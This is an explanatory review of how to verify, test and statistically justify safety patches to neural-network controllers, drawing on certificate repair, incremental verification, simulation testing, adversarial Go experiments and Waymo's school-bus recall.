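*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a controller that already has a barrier certificate. A new obstacle then appears, for example in a mine where vehicles repeat the same routes. The old certificate's unsafe region does not include the obstacle, so the certificate does not prove that the controller will avoid it.

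The method draws a box around the obstacle and keeps the old policy and certificate outside it. By default, the box extends beyond the obstacle by twice the obstacle's width on each side. Inside the box, the method looks for a new certificate in up to three stages:

1. Keep an existing policy and adjust only the last layer of the certificate network. The conditions are then linear, so a standard optimiser can solve them quickly.
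2. Adjust the policy inside the box as well, using the remaining violations as the training loss.
3. Retrain both the policy and the certificate inside the box.

The optimiser checks the conditions only at points on a grid, but it includes a safety margin based on how fast the functions can change between points, so the result holds for the whole box. A final check ensures that the certificate's value still obeys the λ condition when the system crosses into or out of the box, because otherwise the two parts of the proof could not be combined.

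Lv and colleagues introduced five obstacles one after another in each of four small simulated systems. The repair succeeded in all 20 cases. The first stage was enough in 15 of them, usually because it could reuse the policy and certificate from an earlier repair. Half the repairs took 29 seconds or less, but the slowest took more than 15 minutes.

Retraining the whole controller and certificate finished within two hours in only three of the 20 cases. Lv and colleagues report that their method was 17.3 times faster on average, but this figure covers only those three cases, in which the advantage ranged from about 3.5 to 26 times. The cases where retraining timed out probably matter more to a maker with a deadline. The repaired systems lost 16.2% of their reward on average after five obstacles, though some loss is expected when obstacles block the most efficient route.

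The repair failed in all four systems when the box's margin was 60% of the default, and it needed the second or third stage when the margin was 140%. A maker in a hurry could try the repair with several box sizes in parallel.

This method deals with a new hazard rather than a fault that was always in the policy, but a maker could treat a newly discovered dangerous region the same way. The maker would first need a certificate for the old controller, which took between 10 and 21 minutes to create for these small systems.

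### Reusing an old proof

If the maker retrains the policy instead, parameters throughout the policy change and the old proof no longer applies. Incremental verification reuses parts of the old proof to shorten the new one.

Many verifiers work by branch and bound. The program calculates a bound on the network's output, and if the bound is too loose to prove the property, it splits the problem in two, for example by separating the inputs that switch one ReLU unit on from those that leave it off. It continues until it has proved every part or found a counterexample. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) observes that a slightly changed network usually needs much the same splits. The paper's tool, IVAN, saves the tree of splits from the old proof, removes those that helped little and starts the new proof from what remains. In a small worked example,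 this cuts the number of bound calculations from nine to three.

On average (geometric mean), IVAN was 2.4 times faster than verifying from scratch on image classifiers and 3.8 times faster on networks for aircraft collision avoidance. The largest speedup was 43 times. IVAN proves properties of a network's output for a given set of inputs, not of a controller running in a loop. If a closed-loop proof could also be made 3.8 times faster, ISAR's three-hour check of the underwater vehicle would take under an hour. IVAN also requires the old and new networks to have the same architecture, so it suits retraining better than attaching a patch network.

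Other researchers have tried different ways of reusing a proof. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) describes a proof that covers every network whose weights stay within set intervals, so an update inside them needs no new proof. Wider intervals allow larger updates but make the bounds looser. Anisimov and colleagues later used this kind of proof to set the limit on retraining described in the previous section. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) starts from the part of the problem where the old network had a counterexample, which is a quick way to check whether a fix has worked. The time saved depends on how much the network has changed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, also reuse the result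 for a similar network and direct the search towards the parts most likely to contain a counterexample.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) covers a different case, in which the network stays the same but the verification query changes. Its method reuses combinations of splits that the verifier has already ruled out, under conditions that keep the new proof valid. This could help a maker check an existing controller against a new safety requirement.

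### What lies outside the proof

The systems in these closed-loop experiments are small. The car-following problem has two inputs, and the docking and steering problems have four. With about 160 intervals per input, the docking grid already has nearly 700 million cells. A policy that reads camera images has hundreds of thousands of inputs. Kresse and colleagues call scaling to more dimensions the most important remaining challenge.

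The proofs also depend on the equations of motion. In the car-following problem, the vehicle ahead travels at a constant speed. Suppose that speed is 10 m/s, the car behind is travelling at 30 m/s, and both can brake at 8 m/s². If the vehicle ahead holds its speed, a gap of 25 metres is enough to avoid a collision. If it brakes fully, it stops after about 6 metres while the car behind needs 56, so the gap has to be 50 metres. A controller with a valid proof for the constant-speed case could therefore crash from any gap between 25 and 50 metres if the vehicle ahead brakes. Engineers can account for braking by analysing a range of accelerations for the vehicle ahead, but the sets of reachable states then grow faster and the proof is more likely to fail. Pedestrians and other drivers are harder still to model, because nobody has reliable limits on what they will do.

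All three of ReachECO's tasks give the controller exact measurements. Lv and colleagues leave out perception errors, noisy estimates and differences between the model and the real system, although they suggest enlarging the unsafe region when the size of the error is known. That would work for a distance sensor that is never wrong by more than 5 metres, but not for a camera system that fails to detect a motorcycle, because the controller cannot add a margin around a vehicle missing from its input.

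## Testing the patched controller before release

Tests have to cover whatever a proof leaves out, such as cameras, other drivers and the vehicle's computer, and many patched controllers will have no proof at all. The quick, cheap tests should come first, so that a patch that fails one can go back to its developers before anyone books a test track. A sensible order is to reproduce the original failure, compare old and new outputs on recorded data, run the regression suite, search for new failures, simulate the controller in traffic, and then test it on real hardware. If the patch fixes a security flaw, testers also need to try new attacks on the patched controller.

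### Reproducing the failure

The test team should first make the old version fail in the test environment. If it doesn't fail there, a pass by the new version is little evidence that the patch works, because the simulator may leave out whatever caused the accident. Simulators can also give different results in identical runs, so the team needs to repeat the test. If the old version fails in one run out of five, a patch that did nothing would still pass five runs in a row about a third of the time.

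The next step is to vary the conditions of the original failure. Suppose a car-following controller hit a motorcycle at dusk while closing at 15 m/s. Testers can change the closing speed, the light and the motorcycle's position in the lane. If the patched version passes at 15 m/s but fails at 18 m/s, or passes only when the motorcycle is on the left, the patch hasn't fixed the cause of the failure. The tests should also include similar scenes that need no braking, such as a motorcycle parked on the verge, because an overcorrected controller may stop for those too.

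Adding small random disturbances during testing can produce variations that nobody thought to list. When Tappler and colleagues tested their game-playing agents, they replaced the agent's action with a random one 1% of the time. This made the agents visit more states and showed how close their usual path came to a fatal mistake.

### Finding out what else changed

A change impact analysis explains what a change can affect and which tests and proofs the maker must therefore repeat. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends one for every safety-relevant change. A minor change may need only targeted regression tests, while a change to core behaviour may require re-evaluating the whole system. Retraining can change any output, so engineers have to measure the changes.

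Testers feed the same logged inputs to the original and patched controllers and compare the outputs. Ten hours of driving at ten decisions a second gives 360,000 comparisons. If the commanded braking differs by more than 1 m/s² in 0.5% of them, that is 1,800 decisions. Neighbouring decisions usually belong to the same event, so reviewers might have about 100 events to watch. They should rank the events by how close the car was to a collision as well as by the size of the difference. Otherwise, large changes on an empty road will rank above small ones beside a pedestrian. If a patch for handling motorcycles also changes braking in tunnels, the test plan should include tunnels.

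*RADE* (2026), which deals with language-model systems, proposes a simple summary of such comparisons:

D = Pr[ g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x) ]

Here g is the type of outcome each version produces for input x. For a car, the types might be hard braking, gentle braking, holding speed and accelerating. The patch should change some outcomes, so a value above zero is not in itself a failure. The statistic does not count changes within a type, such as braking at 6 m/s² instead of 7, so reviewers also need the size of the differences.

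Recorded inputs come only from states that the old version reached, so comparing outputs on them cannot show where the new version would drift. Li and colleagues tried using the distance between planned and recorded paths as a release rule, though it had proved a poor guide to PlanTF's driving. Two simple versions of the rule would between them have approved seven of the 12 harmful updates. The same measure did detect the updates that had badly damaged the other planner. Comparing outputs on logs is therefore a good way to reject a patch and to choose later tests, but not to approve a release.

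A local patch is much easier to analyze. Engineers can search the old test records for runs that entered the patched states and rerun only those, as long as nothing else in the system has changed.

### Running the regression suite in pairs

The team runs the original and patched controllers on each scenario in the suite, with the same starting state, traffic, weather and random seed. It then counts the negative flips, which are scenarios that the original controller passed and the patched one failed, instead of comparing the two controllers' averages.

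Testers must run both versions of the controller on the same scenarios. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for comparing versions of text classifiers, stores its test set with a hash, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the data. This precaution is useful for controllers too, because a team under pressure may be tempted to adjust a scenario that the patch keeps failing.

Testers should compare the patched controller with the version in service, not with the previous draft of the patch. In the PlanTF runs, Li and colleagues found that the final version's average driving score was only 0.007 lower than that of the versions that had just learned each group of scenarios, but 0.135 lower than the deployed version's score of 0.528. Most of the drop had occurred while the planner was learning each group, so the first comparison missed it.

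Some differences between the old and patched controllers' test results will be noise. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) built a simulator from recordings of real driving and ran unchanged planners in it more than once. At least 5% of episodes changed between a collision and no collision. A maker using such a simulator should run the old controller against itself to measure the noise, and repeat every paired test in which the old and patched controllers get different results.

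### Searching for new failures

A regression suite contains only situations that someone has already thought of or encountered. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) presents a method that looks for others in simulation. An optimiser controls the disturbances, such as sensor errors and the movements of other road users, and tries to cause a failure using the most likely disturbances it can. If p(x_t) is the probability of the disturbance at step t, it looks for a failing run with the highest value of

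Σ log p(x_t)

The search ranks a failure that needs three events with a probability of 0.1 each (score −6.9) above one that needs a single one-in-a-million event (score −13.8).

When testing a patch, the most useful failures to find are those that the old version avoids. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a differential form of the method that runs two versions in parallel simulators and looks for disturbances that make one fail while the other stays safe. Engineers could instead search for failures of the new version and replay each one on the old, but they might spend much of their time on faults that both versions share.

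A search also needs a definition of failure. A collision is easy to detect, but the right speed for driving in fog is harder to define. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by using rules for how behaviour should change when the scene changes. For example, adding fog should not make the car drive faster, whatever the ideal speed may be. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for scenes where two versions of a system break these rules to very different degrees. The method starts from scenes based on real driving data and penalises unrealistic ones. In tests on a simulated end-to-end driving system, it found a larger number of distinct, severe differences than simpler searches did. It also produces short rules describing the conditions in which the versions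 differ.

A search may find nothing because it was too short or controlled the wrong disturbances. Engineers can use the original fault to check for this by reversing the roles and searching for scenes where the old version fails and the new one is safe. If the search cannot rediscover the known fault in the time available, finding no new faults is weak evidence that none exist.

### Why replayed traffic misleads

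The simplest traffic simulation replays a recorded drive, so the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the patched car does. Suppose the recorded car was travelling at 15 m/s with another vehicle 20 metres behind it at the same speed. The patched car slows to 10 m/s for a motorcycle. The replayed vehicle continues at 15 m/s and hits the patched car four seconds later, although a real driver would probably have braked. The test counts the patch's extra caution as a regression.

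Li, Zhao and colleagues measured this effect by running four planners in replayed traffic and again in traffic that could react. Under replay, 39% to 47% of episodes ended in a collision. Across 656 paired episodes, collisions that were not the planner's fault fell from 195 under replay to 9 with reactive traffic. Nearly all of those 195 were rear-end crashes, and only 6% of them followed hard braking by the planner. At-fault collisions rose from 113 to 139. The researchers write in their abstract that replay undercounts at-fault collisions, but the rise was not statistically significant.

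*ReactSim-Bench* (2026) also found many collisions with replayed traffic when the car departed from its recorded path, and far fewer with learned traffic models. However, the models that best imitated recorded driving were not always the best at reacting to something new. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the rule-based vehicles in a widely used planner test with learned ones to make the test more realistic.

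Replay is still useful because its results are reproducible and do not depend on the accuracy of a traffic model. For these reasons, *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) tests with replay, although it trains with reactive traffic. If reactive vehicles always brake in time, the test will miss a patched controller that cuts in too closely, and Li, Zhao and colleagues did not test whether their traffic behaves like real drivers. A maker can use replay for the first second or two, before the new version has moved far from the recorded path, and reactive traffic after that. It should include some inattentive drivers in the reactive traffic and have a person watch any scenario where the two methods give different results.

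### From simulation to the real machine

Simulated camera images can also make test results unreliable. Images reconstructed from a recording get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path. In the *AETHER* tests, one planner's object detection stayed reliable up to about 3 metres from that path, and another's up to about 2 metres. Only 64% of the at-fault collisions in reactive traffic happened while the car was within these limits. *RECAST* (2026) found that changing how a simulator draws other vehicles could change the outcome for the same planner in the same scene.

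*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) reviews 235 studies of differences between simulation and reality. It distinguishes false confidence, where a simulator misses real failures, from false alarms, where the simulator produces failures that do not occur in reality. Only 61 of the studies reported more than one family of measurements, such as sensor accuracy together with driving behaviour, so the literature offers little evidence on which differences change a test result.

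Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared test results directly, using a small indoor car with a camera and a depth sensor. They ran an end-to-end controller that used the camera and a modular one that located obstacles with the depth sensor. On an easy course, both passed every run in every type of test. The harder conditions gave these failures:

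| Controller and course | Real car | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car and sensors, virtual objects added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, difficult obstacles | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, difficult obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |

Simulation would have led a maker to reject a working controller in the first row and release a failing one in each of the other two. When the researchers gave the modular controller the true positions of the obstacles, the real car passed all eight runs, so the controller's failures came from perception. The simulated car also travelled 30% too far under the same throttle commands, and its left turns were 45% too tight. The tests used a toy-sized car and few runs, and a commercial simulator may be much better, but the results show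 that simulation can make a controller look either better or worse than it is.

Testing the old and new versions in the same simulator removes some of this error, because both are subject to the same inaccuracies. This helps less if the patch changes perception, since the new version may respond differently to the simulator's artificial images. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, said that a simulator can be adequate for testing planning or control but unsuitable for testing perception, sensor effects or hardware timing. A patch to a braking rule may therefore need only a few confirming runs on a closed course, while a patch to a camera network needs real sensor data and more track time.

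Before track testing, the patched software should run on the production computer, connected to a simulated vehicle. This is called hardware-in-the-loop testing, and an insulin pump maker can do the same with a real pump and a simulated patient. The test can reveal delays that do not appear on a fast office computer. At 20 m/s, a vehicle travels another metre during an extra 50 milliseconds of computing time. Companies in the interview study compress their networks to run on the vehicle and then repeat the simulation tests. The maker should test the exact file it will ship, because results for the uncompressed network may not apply. Any further testing on public roads can begin in shadow mode, where the new version runs but cannot control the vehicle.

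### Attacking a security fix again

Replaying the original attack shows only that the patch stops that attack. The maker also needs to know whether an attacker who understands the defence can get around it.

Experiments with Go-playing programs show how easily this can happen. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained a program to attack KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it won 97% of its games against an undefended version of KataGo by exploiting KataGo's misjudgement of stones arranged in a ring.

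Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developer had already tried one of them, adding positions from the attack to the program's training. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. The researchers then trained the attacker further against the new version, with 8% of the computing power used for the defence, and the attacker won 92% of games with a slight variation on its old strategy. A separate attacker won 91% with an unrelated trick. When the developer added examples of the newer attacks to the training, another attacker won 56% of games against the resulting version, even though KataGo searched very deeply before each move.

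Another defence trained the attacker and the program in turn for nine rounds. At a moderate search depth, the program learned to beat each attacker it trained against more than 95% of the time. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing power, then won 81% of games. The third defence replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, and the resulting program lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker.

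*Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine-learning models, describes the same cycle more generally. Defences tend to be designed against specific attacks, and researchers then defeat them with other attacks.

Win rates against the Go program do not carry over to physical control. The Go attackers could play a huge number of practice games and make any legal move, and every game had to have a loser. Someone attacking a car has to act through objects, signals or software, and the car may have a second sensor or a runtime guard. But the car is worse off in that its camera can receive an enormous variety of images, while Go allows only a limited set of moves. One attacker's win rate also fell from 81% to 4% when the Go program searched eight times as much, and a controller that must act every tenth of a second usually has no time for extra computation.

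The lesson about testing does apply to patched controllers. A patched controller that resists the old attack may still fail against a close variation that a person would consider the same trick. The maker should give a copy of the patched controller to people who did not build the defence, tell them how it works, and agree on their time and computing budget in advance. These testers should start some searches from the old attack and others from an earlier or more general starting point, which is how Tseng and colleagues found the unrelated trick. They should work in simulation or on a closed course. If they find no successful attack, the release record should state their budget and methods, since a larger effort might still succeed.

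### When there is no time to run everything

Test selection means choosing which tests to run after a change, and prioritisation means choosing their order. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (2025), in which researchers competed to select tests for self-driving cars, reports that cost is generally the greatest limit on the use of simulation.

*Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of updates to simulated cruise control and lane keeping for seven types of vehicle. The full suite had 224 tests and took 59 hours. The paper's method ranks tests by how close the old version came to failing them. On average, it found the first failure on the third test, compared with the fifth for a random order. But one update changed the following distance, which made the old version's margins a poor guide. For that update, the method needed nine tests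 to find a failure, while random ordering needed about three.

To shorten the suite, the researchers looked for scenarios in which all seven vehicles had similar safety margins, and tested only the vehicle with the smallest margin in those scenarios. At the most aggressive setting, this saved about 4 of 15 hours for cruise control and 3 of 9.5 hours for lane keeping. The updates were deliberately harmful, so they knew how many failures there were to find.

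| Change to the controller | Tests that failed | Failures missed by the shortened suite |
|---|---|---|
| Braking limited to 10% of full force | 46 of 133 | 15% |
| Shorter following distance and weaker braking | 23 of 133 | 4% |
| Steering limited to 10% of full range | 33 of 91 | 18% |
| Planning 7 steps ahead instead of 30 | 25 of 91 | 68% |
| Road-curvature signal cut to a tenth | 7 of 91 | 0% |

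Saving three hours is not worth the risk of missing two-thirds of the failures, and nobody knows in advance which row of the table a real patch will resemble. Reordering the tests loses no coverage if the whole suite still runs. Renting more computers is often better than dropping tests, since 20 machines could finish the 59-hour suite in about three hours.

If a maker doesn't have time to run every test, it should always keep those that reproduce the original failure and its variations. It can divide the remaining time between tests that the old version barely passed, tests in situations where the impact analysis found large changes, and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is important because the other choices depend on assumptions about where the patch could do harm. The maker can run the skipped tests during the early stages of the release, when it can still stop the release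 easily.

### Keeping test cases out of the retraining

The retraining methods described earlier use stored examples to protect old behaviour. If those examples also appear in the regression suite, a pass may show only that the policy has learned those particular cases. The team should therefore divide its scenarios into training and test sets before retraining begins, splitting them by incident or by drive. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so splitting by frame would put near-copies of the training data in the test.

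Li and colleagues excluded one group of scenarios, high-speed driving, from their updates. Two protective training methods worked well on the groups they trained on, where path error ended on average only 0.3 to 0.4 metres above its best level. On the high-speed group, the error rose from 4.7 metres to 7.9 metres with one method and 7.2 metres with the other. Testing only the trained groups would not have revealed this increase.

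Test cases can also leak into training through the developers. If they study each failed test and retrain the controller until it passes, the test set has become training data even though nobody copied a file. An independent test team can prevent this by keeping a sealed set of scenarios and running it only on the final candidate. If the candidate fails and the developers learn why, the team needs new scenarios for the next attempt. *RADE* recommends testing every update on both a permanent regression set and a fresh set drawn from different conditions, which would help limit this leakage.

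### One purpose for each patch

An urgent patch should contain only what is needed to remove the hazard. Each additional change makes a failed test harder to diagnose. In a patch with five changes, any of them could be responsible, or any of the ten pairs could be interacting badly. Rolling back the patch would also remove all five changes, including any that the fleet has come to depend on.

Changes unrelated to a safety patch can be hard to spot in a learned controller. Adding last month's driving data to the retraining, updating a software library or changing how the training program averages weights can all alter the policy. In the high-speed result above, for example, more than half of the increase in error appeared after the first update, when Li and colleagues had also switched from averaged weights to raw ones. They could not tell how much of that part of the increase came from the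 new training data.

Waymo's school-bus fault arose from an interaction of this kind. According to NHTSA's recall report, a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. This caused an older feature, meant to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, to make it drive past stopped school buses. The November hotfix also contained other improvements to behaviour around school buses. These were at least related to the hazard, but they make it harder to tell whether the fix itself caused any later change in that behaviour.

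Sometimes two changes depend on each other, as when a new detector requires a planner that can read its output. The maker then has to release them together, but it can still test each with a stand-in for the other and record which tests apply to which change. Other improvements can wait for the next scheduled release, even if they are ready, because testing them in the hotfix would take time needed to test the hazard fix.

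## Deciding how much test evidence is enough

A patch that passes all its tests may still contain a fault that the tests missed. The more tests it passes, the rarer such a fault must be, so a maker can calculate how many tests are needed to support a given claim about how rare faults are. The maker then has to decide whether supporting that claim is worth delaying the patch.

### The rule of three

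Suppose a controller fails in a fraction p of trials and the trials are independent. Its chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean trials, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If a controller passes n independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A controller with a higher rate would have less than a one-in-20 chance of passing every trial.

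For regressions, each trial is a scenario that the team runs on both the old and patched versions, and a failure is a negative flip. If 3,000 matched pairs produce no flips, the flip rate is below about 0.1%. That may still be too high for a fleet that meets 10,000 comparable situations a day, because it could have up to ten regressions daily. If the team finds flips, the 3 in the formula rises to 4.7 for one flip, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three.

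The rule describes ordinary driving only if the scenarios are a random sample of it. Regression suites usually aren't, because engineers fill them with difficult cases and past failures. The trials also have to be independent. If 3,000 scenarios come from 100 drives, and the fault depends on something that lasts a whole drive, such as a dirty camera, the team has only about 100 independent trials and a limit of 3%.

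Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated that when an assessor has some doubt that trials are independent, confidence in the software at first rises with each failure-free trial but eventually falls towards zero. This is because a very long clean run may only mean that conditions stayed easy, so testers should spread their trials over different days, places and weather.

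In a noisy simulator, some scenarios will flip from pass to fail even if the patch is harmless. Suppose the old version is run twice on the same 1,000 scenarios, and 25 pass the first time but fail the second. The patched version fails 40 that the old one passed. Chance alone can produce a difference of about 16, so the 15 extra flips don't show whether the patch broke anything.

### How long a fleet must drive

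Waymo's school-bus fault provides realistic numbers for an illustration. According to NHTSA's recall report, Waymo knew of 12 related citations, dated from 25 September to 14 November 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reported that the company drove about two million miles a week. At that pace, Waymo drove roughly 14.3 million miles in those 50 days, which gives a rate of 0.84 citations per million miles.

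To show a tenfold reduction, the maker needs evidence that the citation rate is below 0.084 per million miles. By the rule of three, that requires about 36 million miles (3/0.084) without a citation. Driving that far would take 18 weeks at two million miles a week. Waymo later reported driving more than four million miles a week, which would cut the time to about nine weeks.

The starting rate is uncertain. Twelve events are compatible with a long-run average of 6 to 21 over the same distance, so the 18 weeks could be as few as 10 or as many as 35. The count also includes events from after 5 November, when the hotfix began reaching cars.

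A fix that has had no effect is much easier to detect. The fleet would still receive about 1.7 citations a week, as before, and the chance of two weeks without one would be 3.5%. A maker can therefore learn within two weeks that a fix has probably failed, but may need months to show that it has worked well.

### Better things to count than miles

Most miles don't test a school-bus fix. If the 18 weeks included ten weeks of summer holiday, the fleet would add 20 million clean miles while meeting hardly any school buses. Counting encounters with stopped buses leaves those miles out. The maker can also collect encounters faster by sending supervised cars past schools when buses are running, or by staging encounters on a closed course.

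The number of trials needed also depends on the old version's failure rate per trial. To show a tenfold cut, testers need to run about 30 divided by that rate, so a test needs few repetitions if the old version often failed it. The last two rows below use invented rates.

| What the maker counts | Old failure rate | Clean trials needed to show a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per mile driven | 0.84 per million miles | 36 million miles |
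| Wrong moves per encounter with a stopped bus, from the cars' own logs | 2% | 1,500 encounters |
| Wrong moves per staged test that recreates the trigger | 30% | 100 tests |

If the fleet met 1,000 stopped buses a week, the second method would take a week and a half. The staged tests might take a few days, but they cover only the trigger the engineers know about. A maker could use the staged tests to approve the release and count encounters afterwards.

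Citations also miss many events. The first event that Waymo linked to the fault, on 22 September, did not lead to a citation. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the school district to Waymo, lists 19 illegal passes in that district alone. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the district's covers a longer period and does not separate the passes by cause. The district's drivers had not reported any of these passes. Staff found them by reviewing bus footage after an incident in Georgia, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. They could do this because the district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, School Transportation News reports.

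A change in the number of citations may therefore reflect a change in who is watching for violations. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but the period includes a summer holiday. A count of violations from the cars' logs would be better evidence.

The maker should also record the cause of each event. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator NTSB, describes a car that passed a school bus in January 2026 after a remote worker responded incorrectly to its query about the bus's signals. A total that mixes such events with planning errors cannot show whether a fix to the planner worked.

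### The mileage argument

The best-known use of this arithmetic is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research organisation RAND. Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. They concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety on deaths and injuries before release, although a few million miles could establish an acceptable injury rate if the cars performed perfectly.

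At the time, Google's self-driving fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, but it says that is still too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. It reports large reductions in serious-injury crashes, which are more common than deaths. It pools miles from many software versions because separating them would reduce the comparison's statistical power.

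Pooling miles across versions is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but it gives little evidence about a new patch. If a fleet drives four million miles a week and receives a new version every six weeks, each version covers 24 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance only shows that the death rate is below 12.5 per 100 million miles, a limit more than 11 times the rate for human drivers.

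*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock treat a car's mileage as the only thing known about it. The post argues that developers take many precautions before a car drives anywhere, so it is more realistic to work out how much the driving adds to the confidence they already had.

Conservative Bayesian inference is one way to decide how much test evidence is enough. An assessor states a few beliefs that the evidence can support, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. The calculation uses the test results to update every probability distribution that fits those beliefs, then takes the lowest confidence that any of them gives.

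*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) used this method to decide how much old evidence still counts after driving conditions change. In its example, 200 failure-free scenarios in the new conditions gave 84.4% confidence that the failure rate was below one in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raised this to 89.9%. Those 1,000 scenarios raised confidence about as much as 120 new ones would have, and the benefit of adding more old scenarios levelled off.

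In the example, the researchers assumed 90% confidence that the new conditions were no worse than the old. They changed the season but not the software, and left software updates to future work. A maker that assumed the same about a retrained policy would be assuming much of what its tests are meant to establish. The assumption would be easier to justify for a local patch, which leaves the controller's output identical outside the repaired states.

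Salako and Muhammad likewise restrict their results to the period between significant software updates. They also found that incomplete records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even with cautious statistics. If the log shows that a safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm, the assessor has to consider both possibilities. In their most cautious model, confidence stays at zero after two failures, however many successes follow. The test log for a safety patch should therefore record the type of each failure as well as the total number.

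A maker doesn't need to prove a lifetime of safety before the first release. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes this point about aircraft. Flight tests might provide 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 series had made more than 62 million. But certification initially requires confidence only in the first few months of operation by a small number of aircraft. If those months pass without a failure, they support confidence in the next period, with a larger fleet. The same reasoning supports releasing a patch to a few vehicles first.

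### Tests that can stop at any time

The rule of three assumes that the team chose the number of trials in advance. Suppose it needs 300 clean trials to show a failure rate below 1%. A controller that fails exactly 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing them all. But if the team restarts the count after each failure without changing the controller, it will eventually get 300 clean trials in a row, after about 1,900 trials on average.

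Adding trials to an inconclusive fixed-size test and analysing it again invalidates its error rate, as Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* A sequential test lets the team check the results after every trial and decide whether to continue.

A simple version keeps a running score. Suppose a 1% failure rate is unacceptable and the team hopes for 0.1%. The score starts at 1, and each result multiplies it by how much more likely that result is at the hoped-for rate:

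- a pass multiplies the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009
- a failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1

If the true failure rate is 1% or more, the score does not grow on average. Its chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most one in 20, by Ville's inequality. The team can therefore stop testing as soon as the score reaches 20 and accept the patch with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, no matter how often it has checked the results.

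With no failures, this test takes 332 trials, compared with 299 for a fixed-size test. In exchange for the 33 extra trials, the team can continue after a failure instead of starting again. A failure divides the score by ten, which takes about 254 more passes to make up. The team can also abandon a bad patch at any time, because doing so doesn't involve claiming that the patch is safe.

Snyder and colleagues developed a sequential test for comparing two robot policies. The evaluator sets the permitted error rate and a maximum number of trials. After each pair of trials, the evaluator uses the results to decide whether to declare one policy better or run another pair. The test needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best existing sequential methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that sequential testing used 25–35% fewer simulations than a fixed-size comparison, and saved more when the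 score gave partial credit. For a car, testers could record the closest distance to another vehicle instead of only whether there was a crash. Engineers with several candidate repairs could use a method like *AnyRank* (2026), which ranks policies using sequential testing.

### Estimating rare failures

Plain simulation is inefficient when failures are rare. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) explains that the number of runs needed for a given relative precision grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the probability of failure. Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator, then corrects the estimate for that change.

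For example, suppose the vehicle ahead brakes hard in one of every 1,000 ordinary scenes. Testers make it brake hard in half of their 10,000 simulated scenes. Hard braking is now 500 times too common, so each of those scenes gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If 50 of them end in a crash and no other scene does, the estimated crash rate in ordinary driving is

50 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.00001

or one crash per 100,000 scenes. Plain simulation would have needed about five million runs to produce 50 crashes.

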